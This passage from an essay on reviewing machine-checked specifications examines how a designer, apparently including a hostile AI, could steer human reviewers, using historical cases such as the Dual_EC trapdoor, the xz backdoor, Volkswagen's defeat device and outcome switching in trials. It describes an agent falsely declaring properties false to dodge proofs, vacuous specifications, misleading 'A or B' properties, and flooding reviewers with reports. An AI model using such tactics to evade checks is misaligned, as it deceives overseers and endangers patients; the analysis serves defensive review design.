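*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule like Philipp's to proofs about models of distributed computer systems. The agent searching for a proof can't edit the specification, but it may declare a property false. A second agent, with no memory of the first one's work, then retraces the supposed counterexample. It is told to push back hard, because the first agent could declare a property false to avoid a difficult proof. In one run, the second agent rejected the claim, and the first agent then proved the property.

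The false alarm at most saved that agent some work, but a hostile designer could use one to get a looser specification. The rule stops the designer from rewriting a requirement itself, but the hospital still has to judge the report and decide whether to keep the requirement.

### Whether people notice a mismatch

People must still decide whether a formal statement means what they want. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no program can fully take over this job because only the user knows which behaviour they intended. Ordinary words can be misread. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which people sometimes use to include zero. It adds that language models may omit part of a sentence when translating it.

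People do catch such errors. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, describes an AI-written formal description of bank transfers. It came with a correct proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in the bank. But the description didn't require the person making a transfer to own the account being debited. Taking money from someone else's account doesn't change the total, so the proof could not have exposed the problem. Farchi noticed the omission when reading the description and restored the condition. This was a favourable case, because the description was short and the original English text had stated the condition.

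Mathematicians take similar care with formal statements. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that the most important review of a machine-checked proof now happens when people write the statement, before anyone attempts the proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, shows how subtle this can be. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the formal version has to assign one. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real one. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

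*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes this review as a separate stage. Reviewers compared the definitions and statements with the mathematical sources before considering the proofs, with a written explanation next to each formal statement. If someone corrected a statement that other parts relied on, the team reopened the affected reviews. A hospital could organize its own review the same way.

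An unexpectedly easy proof can be a sign that the specification is wrong. In the project described in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI looks for errors in formal versions of theorems from a leading journal, and people then review its suggestions. Under the project's instructions, a simple proof or disproof is welcome, because an easy proof of a deep theorem suggests that the formal version is wrong. Strelbytska and colleagues found that, of the 13,608 properties their AI translator judged provable, it turned 1,235 (9%) into statements that passed verification without any proof or were otherwise empty. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious if a designer immediately proves something that engineers expected to be hard.

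The warning doesn't always appear. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a contest problem whose formal version requires an extra solution. Both versions are correct and provable, so a reader has to compare them to see that they differ.

It is unclear how often people miss such differences. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) compared AI judges with human experts on statements that were likely to contain errors, but only one expert assessed each statement, so the comparison can show whether the AI agrees with the expert but not how often experts overlook a mismatch. Researchers could measure that by hiding known mismatches among correct statements, as they hid old cancers among ordinary mammograms. They could also test for steering by letting an AI choose which correct statements to show and how to describe them.

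Such an AI could exploit the difference between logic and ordinary reasoning. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues from research in psychology that people infer more from true statements than logic supports. If they read "A or B", they assume that B is possible, though the statement is true whenever A is. They also tend to take "if A, then B" to mean "if B, then A" as well.

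Suppose the designer of a drug pump proves that the pump stops its motor or sounds an alarm whenever the dose gets too high. This is true even of a pump that only sounds the alarm, but a nurse would probably assume that the pump can stop the motor. Or suppose the designer proves that a green light is on whenever the dose is safe. This is true even of a pump whose green light never goes out, but many people would conclude that a green light means a safe dose. A reviewer could catch both tricks by asking, for each property, what the worst pump that satisfies it would do.

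## Recorded cases from cryptography, open-source software, car testing and medicine

Government agencies, companies and researchers have had chances to influence how other people checked their work, and some did so. The designers in these cases were human and supplied no machine-checked proofs, but their reviewers faced a similar problem. Much of the evidence they saw was true, and someone with an interest in the outcome had influenced what it covered.

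### A random-number standard with a possible secret key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys. Computers usually collect a little real randomness and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys.

In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four such generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

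Dual_EC uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Software can multiply a point by a whole number to get another point, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the two points. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the result. It then multiplies P by *s* and uses the horizontal coordinate of that result as the new *s*.

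As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain, this is safe only if nobody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Someone who knows *d* can rebuild the point *s*Q from an output and multiply it by *d*:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

That gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, and so its later outputs. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Whoever picks the points can easily choose them so as to know *d*, and the points look no different from ones chosen without knowing it.

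The NSA picked the points used in Dual_EC. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a workshop, where the point Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. Johnson added that a more transparent procedure could have produced Q, but the NSA had blocked the idea. He said, "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

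One of NIST's criteria was that nobody should be able to distinguish a generator's output from random bits, and in 2006 outside researchers showed that Dual_EC's output was biased. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, assessed the episode for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He thinks the bias should have disqualified Dual_EC. NIST could have removed the bias by discarding more of each output, which would also have closed the trapdoor. The NSA said that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

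The standards group also learned about the possible trapdoor in 2005. NIST responded with an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it advised them not to and certified only products that used the NSA's points.

NIST deferred to the NSA partly because it had no elliptic-curve expert on staff. In one draft, Kelsey marked "the limit of my competence" and asked colleagues or "one of the NSA guys" for help. He adds in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) that the editing committee ignored or played down outside feedback and that a member championed Dual_EC.

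Two Microsoft researchers described the trapdoor publicly in August 2007. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and it kept the algorithm. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC and, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, removed it from the standard in June 2015. Dozens of commercial software libraries had offered the algorithm in the meantime. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of them.

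To test whether the trapdoor would work in practice, researchers replaced P and Q in several libraries with points for which they knew *d*. Using 16 processors, they broke an encrypted connection made with one RSA library in under three seconds. The hardest case in Microsoft's library took about three hours.

Nobody has published the *d* for the NSA's own points. Felten considers a trapdoor highly likely. Richard George, a former NSA cryptographer, denies it in Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists* and insists that the points were random. In the same article, NIST's Donna Dodson concedes that her organization asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether it could have one. In other words, NIST tried to judge the designer's honesty, although it could have determined from the mathematics alone that the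 worst permitted choice of Q was intolerable.

### Nothing up my sleeve

Cryptographers have tried to remove the designer's freedom to choose such numbers. A common type of elliptic curve has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, and a standard has to specify which b to use. If some curves have a weakness that only the designer knows about, the designer will want to choose one of those.

For the curves in another NIST standard, the NSA supplied a starting number, or *seed*, which a hash function turned into the curve. Nobody can choose a hash function's output and work back to an input that produces it, but a designer can still try many seeds. Felten notes that if one curve in a million were secretly weak, the NSA would have needed about a million attempts to find a seed that leads to one. He knows of no evidence that the agency knew of such a weakness.

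*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), a satirical guide for saboteurs, shows how little computing these attempts take. The researchers had no real weakness to exploit, so they used a harmless stand-in. They required the curve's coefficient b to start with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which happens once in about 4.3 billion tries. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable 256-bit curve within seven hours.

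The usual defense against this trick is a *nothing-up-my-sleeve number*, named after the magician who shows an empty sleeve. The designer takes the seed from a famous constant such as π or e, whose digits no spy agency could have chosen. Brainpool, a German consortium unhappy with NIST's unexplained seeds, generated its curves this way.

However, the designer still chooses which constant to use and what to do with it. Bernstein and colleagues counted the options that would look innocent. They allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, about two places to start reading the digits, rounding or cutting off the last digit (a factor of about 1.5), and ten variants of one respected hash function. Multiplied together, these give

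34 × 2 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 1,000 procedures,

and there are more choices to make, such as how long the seed should be and how to change it after a failed attempt. In the end they ran about a million procedures. They wanted the characters BADA55 to appear anywhere in one of the curve's two coefficients, which has a probability of about 1 in 136,000, so they could expect seven or eight successes.

They presented one success, a curve based on the cosine of 1, as a new and improved standard. They gave a respectable reason for every choice, such as using the latest hash function at its highest security level. They also published a second curve, based on e, that contained the same string, to show readers that they had chosen the string beforehand and hadn't just searched a few curves for something funny.

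A designer who can pick from a million procedures has about 20 bits of choice, which by the earlier count is enough to turn a one-in-a-million danger into a likely one. A reviewer who sees only the finished procedure can't tell how many others the designer tried. Bernstein and colleagues report that people find it hard to believe there could be so many procedures, because they notice only a few of the choices.

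A published procedure also provides no check unless someone runs it. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's, it produced none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. A later document described a procedure that does produce them, but Bernstein and colleagues could find no public mention of the mismatch. There is no sign of sabotage. For about ten years, apparently, either nobody checked or nobody who checked reported the problem.

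Felten recommends choosing such numbers at random in a public ceremony. This works like randomly choosing a check after the designer submits the work, because the designer has no choices left by the time the numbers are drawn. The organizers would have to settle the whole procedure beforehand, and they must not be able to rerun the ceremony to get a result they prefer.

### Taking over from the reviewer

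Curve standards have written criteria, but much open-source software depends on the judgement of one or two volunteers, called *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan put a back door into xz, a widely used program for compressing files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how this person got into a position to do so.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the xz project in October 2021 and several more over the following months. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was slow to deal with patches sent to the mailing list. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain about the delays, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Someone called Dennis Ens complained too. In June Collin explained that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Kumar accused him of choking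 the project. Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's health but that "the community desires more", and suggested handing xz over to someone else.

Collin answered at the end of June that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. By December 2022 Jia Tan was adding changes directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and had an automated testing service send its bug reports to them. The back door followed in February 2024. Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities, since their addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

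Collin may have missed some of the groundwork for the attack in changes he handled himself, but Jia Tan could add the back door without his approval. Jia Tan had spent more than a year working to become a reviewer, and won the role on the evidence of genuine, useful patches. A hospital with a fixed specification for its pumps would be vulnerable to the same approach if the designer could influence who applies the specification.

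The engineer Andres Freund found the back door in xz five weeks after it was added, while investigating what looked like an ordinary performance problem. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. Freund had no role in the project, and the project's own review would not have exposed the attack.

### More reports than maintainers can read

Collin was overworked before AI could write convincing bug reports, and the load on maintainers has grown a great deal since then. The best records of this increase come from Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

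During 2025, curl received more and more worthless AI-written reports of security holes. LWN, a Linux news site, describes what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried. He made people who submitted reports declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little. At the start of 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

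Then the reports got better, which made them harder to handle. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that curl was again confirming 15% to 16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, and that many others described ordinary bugs. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, more than one a day, and were usually long and detailed. On one day that month curl received 18, which Stenberg compared in his weekly email (2026) to two months' worth two years earlier. Dismissing a bad report takes little time, but assessing a good one can take hours or days, and about five in six reports still turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

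A Linux Foundation survey found that AI-generated junk hits large open-source projects hardest and that their maintainers now name burnout as their top concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026). Google paused its rewards for open-source bug reports because its staff couldn't keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). The security engineer Filippo Valsorda argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now working out which possible flaws are real. He says strangers can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to trust their judgement.

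The curl project had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and in November 2026 the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| What the maintainers decided | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the last report would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the report warned about. The maintainers noticed, but a tired reviewer might miss such a mistake, and a hostile AI could make it on purpose.

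Stenberg also mentions that curl has gradually raised the bar for what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. This may well be sensible, since many of the reported problems would never affect a real user, but the change came while many reports were coming in. A designer that wanted a minor-looking flaw to survive would benefit from a higher bar, and could help raise it by sending hundreds of trivial findings.

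As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to steer curl's maintainers towards a particular decision, so this is evidence about overload, not manipulation. But it shows that true and mostly useful information can exhaust a careful team, which is consistent with the laboratory findings on fatigue and volume.

One response is to stop accepting reports, as the curl team did with vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from it but said it was too early to be sure. Another response is to have someone else sort the reports, though the maintainers then depend on whoever does the sorting. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), thousands of raw AI findings were reduced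 to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### A test that the car could recognize

Regulators, not carmakers, chose the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on. They fixed it years in advance and published it in detail, down to the speed the car must hold at each second while its wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory. The test was a good one in that it was closed to change, but the manufacturers knew it as well as the regulators did.

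Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, it used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American rules also required manufacturers to disclose any device that changes how the emissions controls work, and Volkswagen did not disclose this one.

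The measurements on the rollers were accurate. They showed that the car met the limit during the test, and regulators and buyers concluded from this that it met the limit on the road.

The fraud came to light because researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. They weren't trying to catch anyone. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly complied. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, so California's regulator asked for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but they still exceeded the limit when the regulator retested them. The company admitted the fraud only when regulators refused to approve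 its diesels for the next year.

Within days of its notice, the EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without telling them which. The European Union was already preparing an on-road test, which became binding for new models in 2017. A car now has to drive with instruments attached for at least an hour and a half, in town, in the country and on the motorway. Traffic, hills and weather differ each time, so the maker can't program the car for one known sequence. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later lowered that allowance.

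The change seems to have reduced nitrogen oxide emissions. In 2017 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that European diesels built to the newest standard, but approved before the on-road test, emitted more than four times the limit in real driving. Roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars have since shown much lower emissions from diesels approved under the on-road rules.

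Official carbon dioxide figures still came from laboratory tests. In 2024 the European Commission published data from fuel meters inside the cars, which showed that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, mainly because the test procedure assumed that people would charge them and drive them on electricity far more often than they do. Manufacturers did not have to cheat to produce this gap, because it came from the procedure's assumptions, and a designer could have found those assumptions and built cars to take advantage of them.

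### Outcomes chosen before the results

A medical trial can measure dozens of things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that features only that outcome can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. To prevent this, journals and regulators ask researchers to register a trial publicly before it starts and to name its *primary outcome*, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005.

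Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when trial registration had become the norm, 2 (8%) did. About half of the later trials still found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome, and before registration some of those might have been reported as the main result.

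Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 57% to 8%. Heart patients received better standard care by the 2000s, which left less for a new drug to improve, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. In a broader comparison of registered and unregistered trials published in a single month, Odutayo and colleagues (2017) found little difference in how often the two groups reported positive results.

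Registration also doesn't stop researchers from changing which outcomes they report. In late 2015 the COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked every trial published over about six weeks in five leading medical journals. It compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial if that was public, and otherwise with the trial's registry entry. Only 9 of the 67 trials reported everything as planned or declared the changes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes each.

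Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* disputed COMPare's criticism. They objected that registry entries are often sketchy, that COMPare had misjudged some papers, and that outcomes chosen in advance can be poor ones, which reviewers may rightly ask authors to change. The last point is fair, and it applies to any specification fixed early. But COMPare was complaining about undeclared changes, and the reporting guidelines that these journals endorse already allow changes if authors declare and explain them.

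Later audits also found that the problem is common. A 2023 review by the TARG Meta-Research Group combined dozens of comparisons between registrations and papers and estimated that a primary outcome differed in about a third of studies, though the rate varied widely between fields and audits. Enforcement of related rules has been weak too. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of trials covered by an American law had posted their results within the required year, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

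Psychology journals have tried a stronger version called a registered report. The journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, which commits the reviewer as well as the author. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of such papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap.

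Researchers in a trial write the criteria themselves, unlike a hospital with its own specification. This can work because the researchers don't yet know the results. A designer that already knows its pump's faults could register in advance only properties the pump has, and then report all of them faithfully.

### When fixing the criteria early helped

| Case | Who set the criteria, and when | What escaped | Who or what exposed it |
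|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | A standards group that included the NSA, during drafting | A possible trapdoor in the NSA's points | Outside cryptographers, then leaked documents |
| BADA55 (a demonstration) | The designer, after trying about a million procedures | The discarded procedures | The authors themselves |
| xz | No written criteria. The maintainer judged each patch | The contributor's purpose | An engineer outside the project, by chance |
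| Volkswagen | Regulators, years before | Emissions outside the test | Researchers who drove the cars on roads |
| Medical trials | The researchers, before the results | Undeclared changes of outcome | Outside auditors |

Fixing criteria early gave reviewers a standard but didn't ensure that they enforced it. NIST had a rule against biased output and waived it. Brainpool published curves that didn't match its own published procedure. Medical journals could easily check the registered outcomes but printed different ones. California's regulator was more successful because it tested the recalled cars itself and could refuse to approve new ones. It also had independent measurements, so it didn't need to win an argument with Volkswagen's engineers about why the readings were high.

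Enforcement couldn't have fixed the original emissions test, though. Every Volkswagen that passed had met the written limit on the rollers, so more laboratory inspectors would have recorded more passes. The criteria were incomplete, and the car's software could detect when they applied, so a stricter limit wouldn't have helped either. Regulators had to measure something new, in conditions the maker couldn't predict.

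A proof about a pump covers every situation in the model, so the pump can't pass by recognizing a test and behaving well only then, the way a car can during twenty minutes on rollers. It can still behave differently in situations the model leaves out, as the plug-in hybrids did when their owners didn't charge them.

These are also only the cases that somebody discovered, and luck played a large part. Freund could have ignored an odd performance problem, and the university researchers could have tested three other cars. The Dual_EC trapdoor was public for six years before leaked documents led NIST to act. Such cases can't show how often steering succeeds, and they probably overrepresent clumsy attempts. COMPare is a partial exception, because it checked every trial in its five journals over a set period, not just suspicious ones. However, it could detect only departures from the registered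 plan, so it would have found no fault with a trial whose researchers had registered a flattering outcome from the start.
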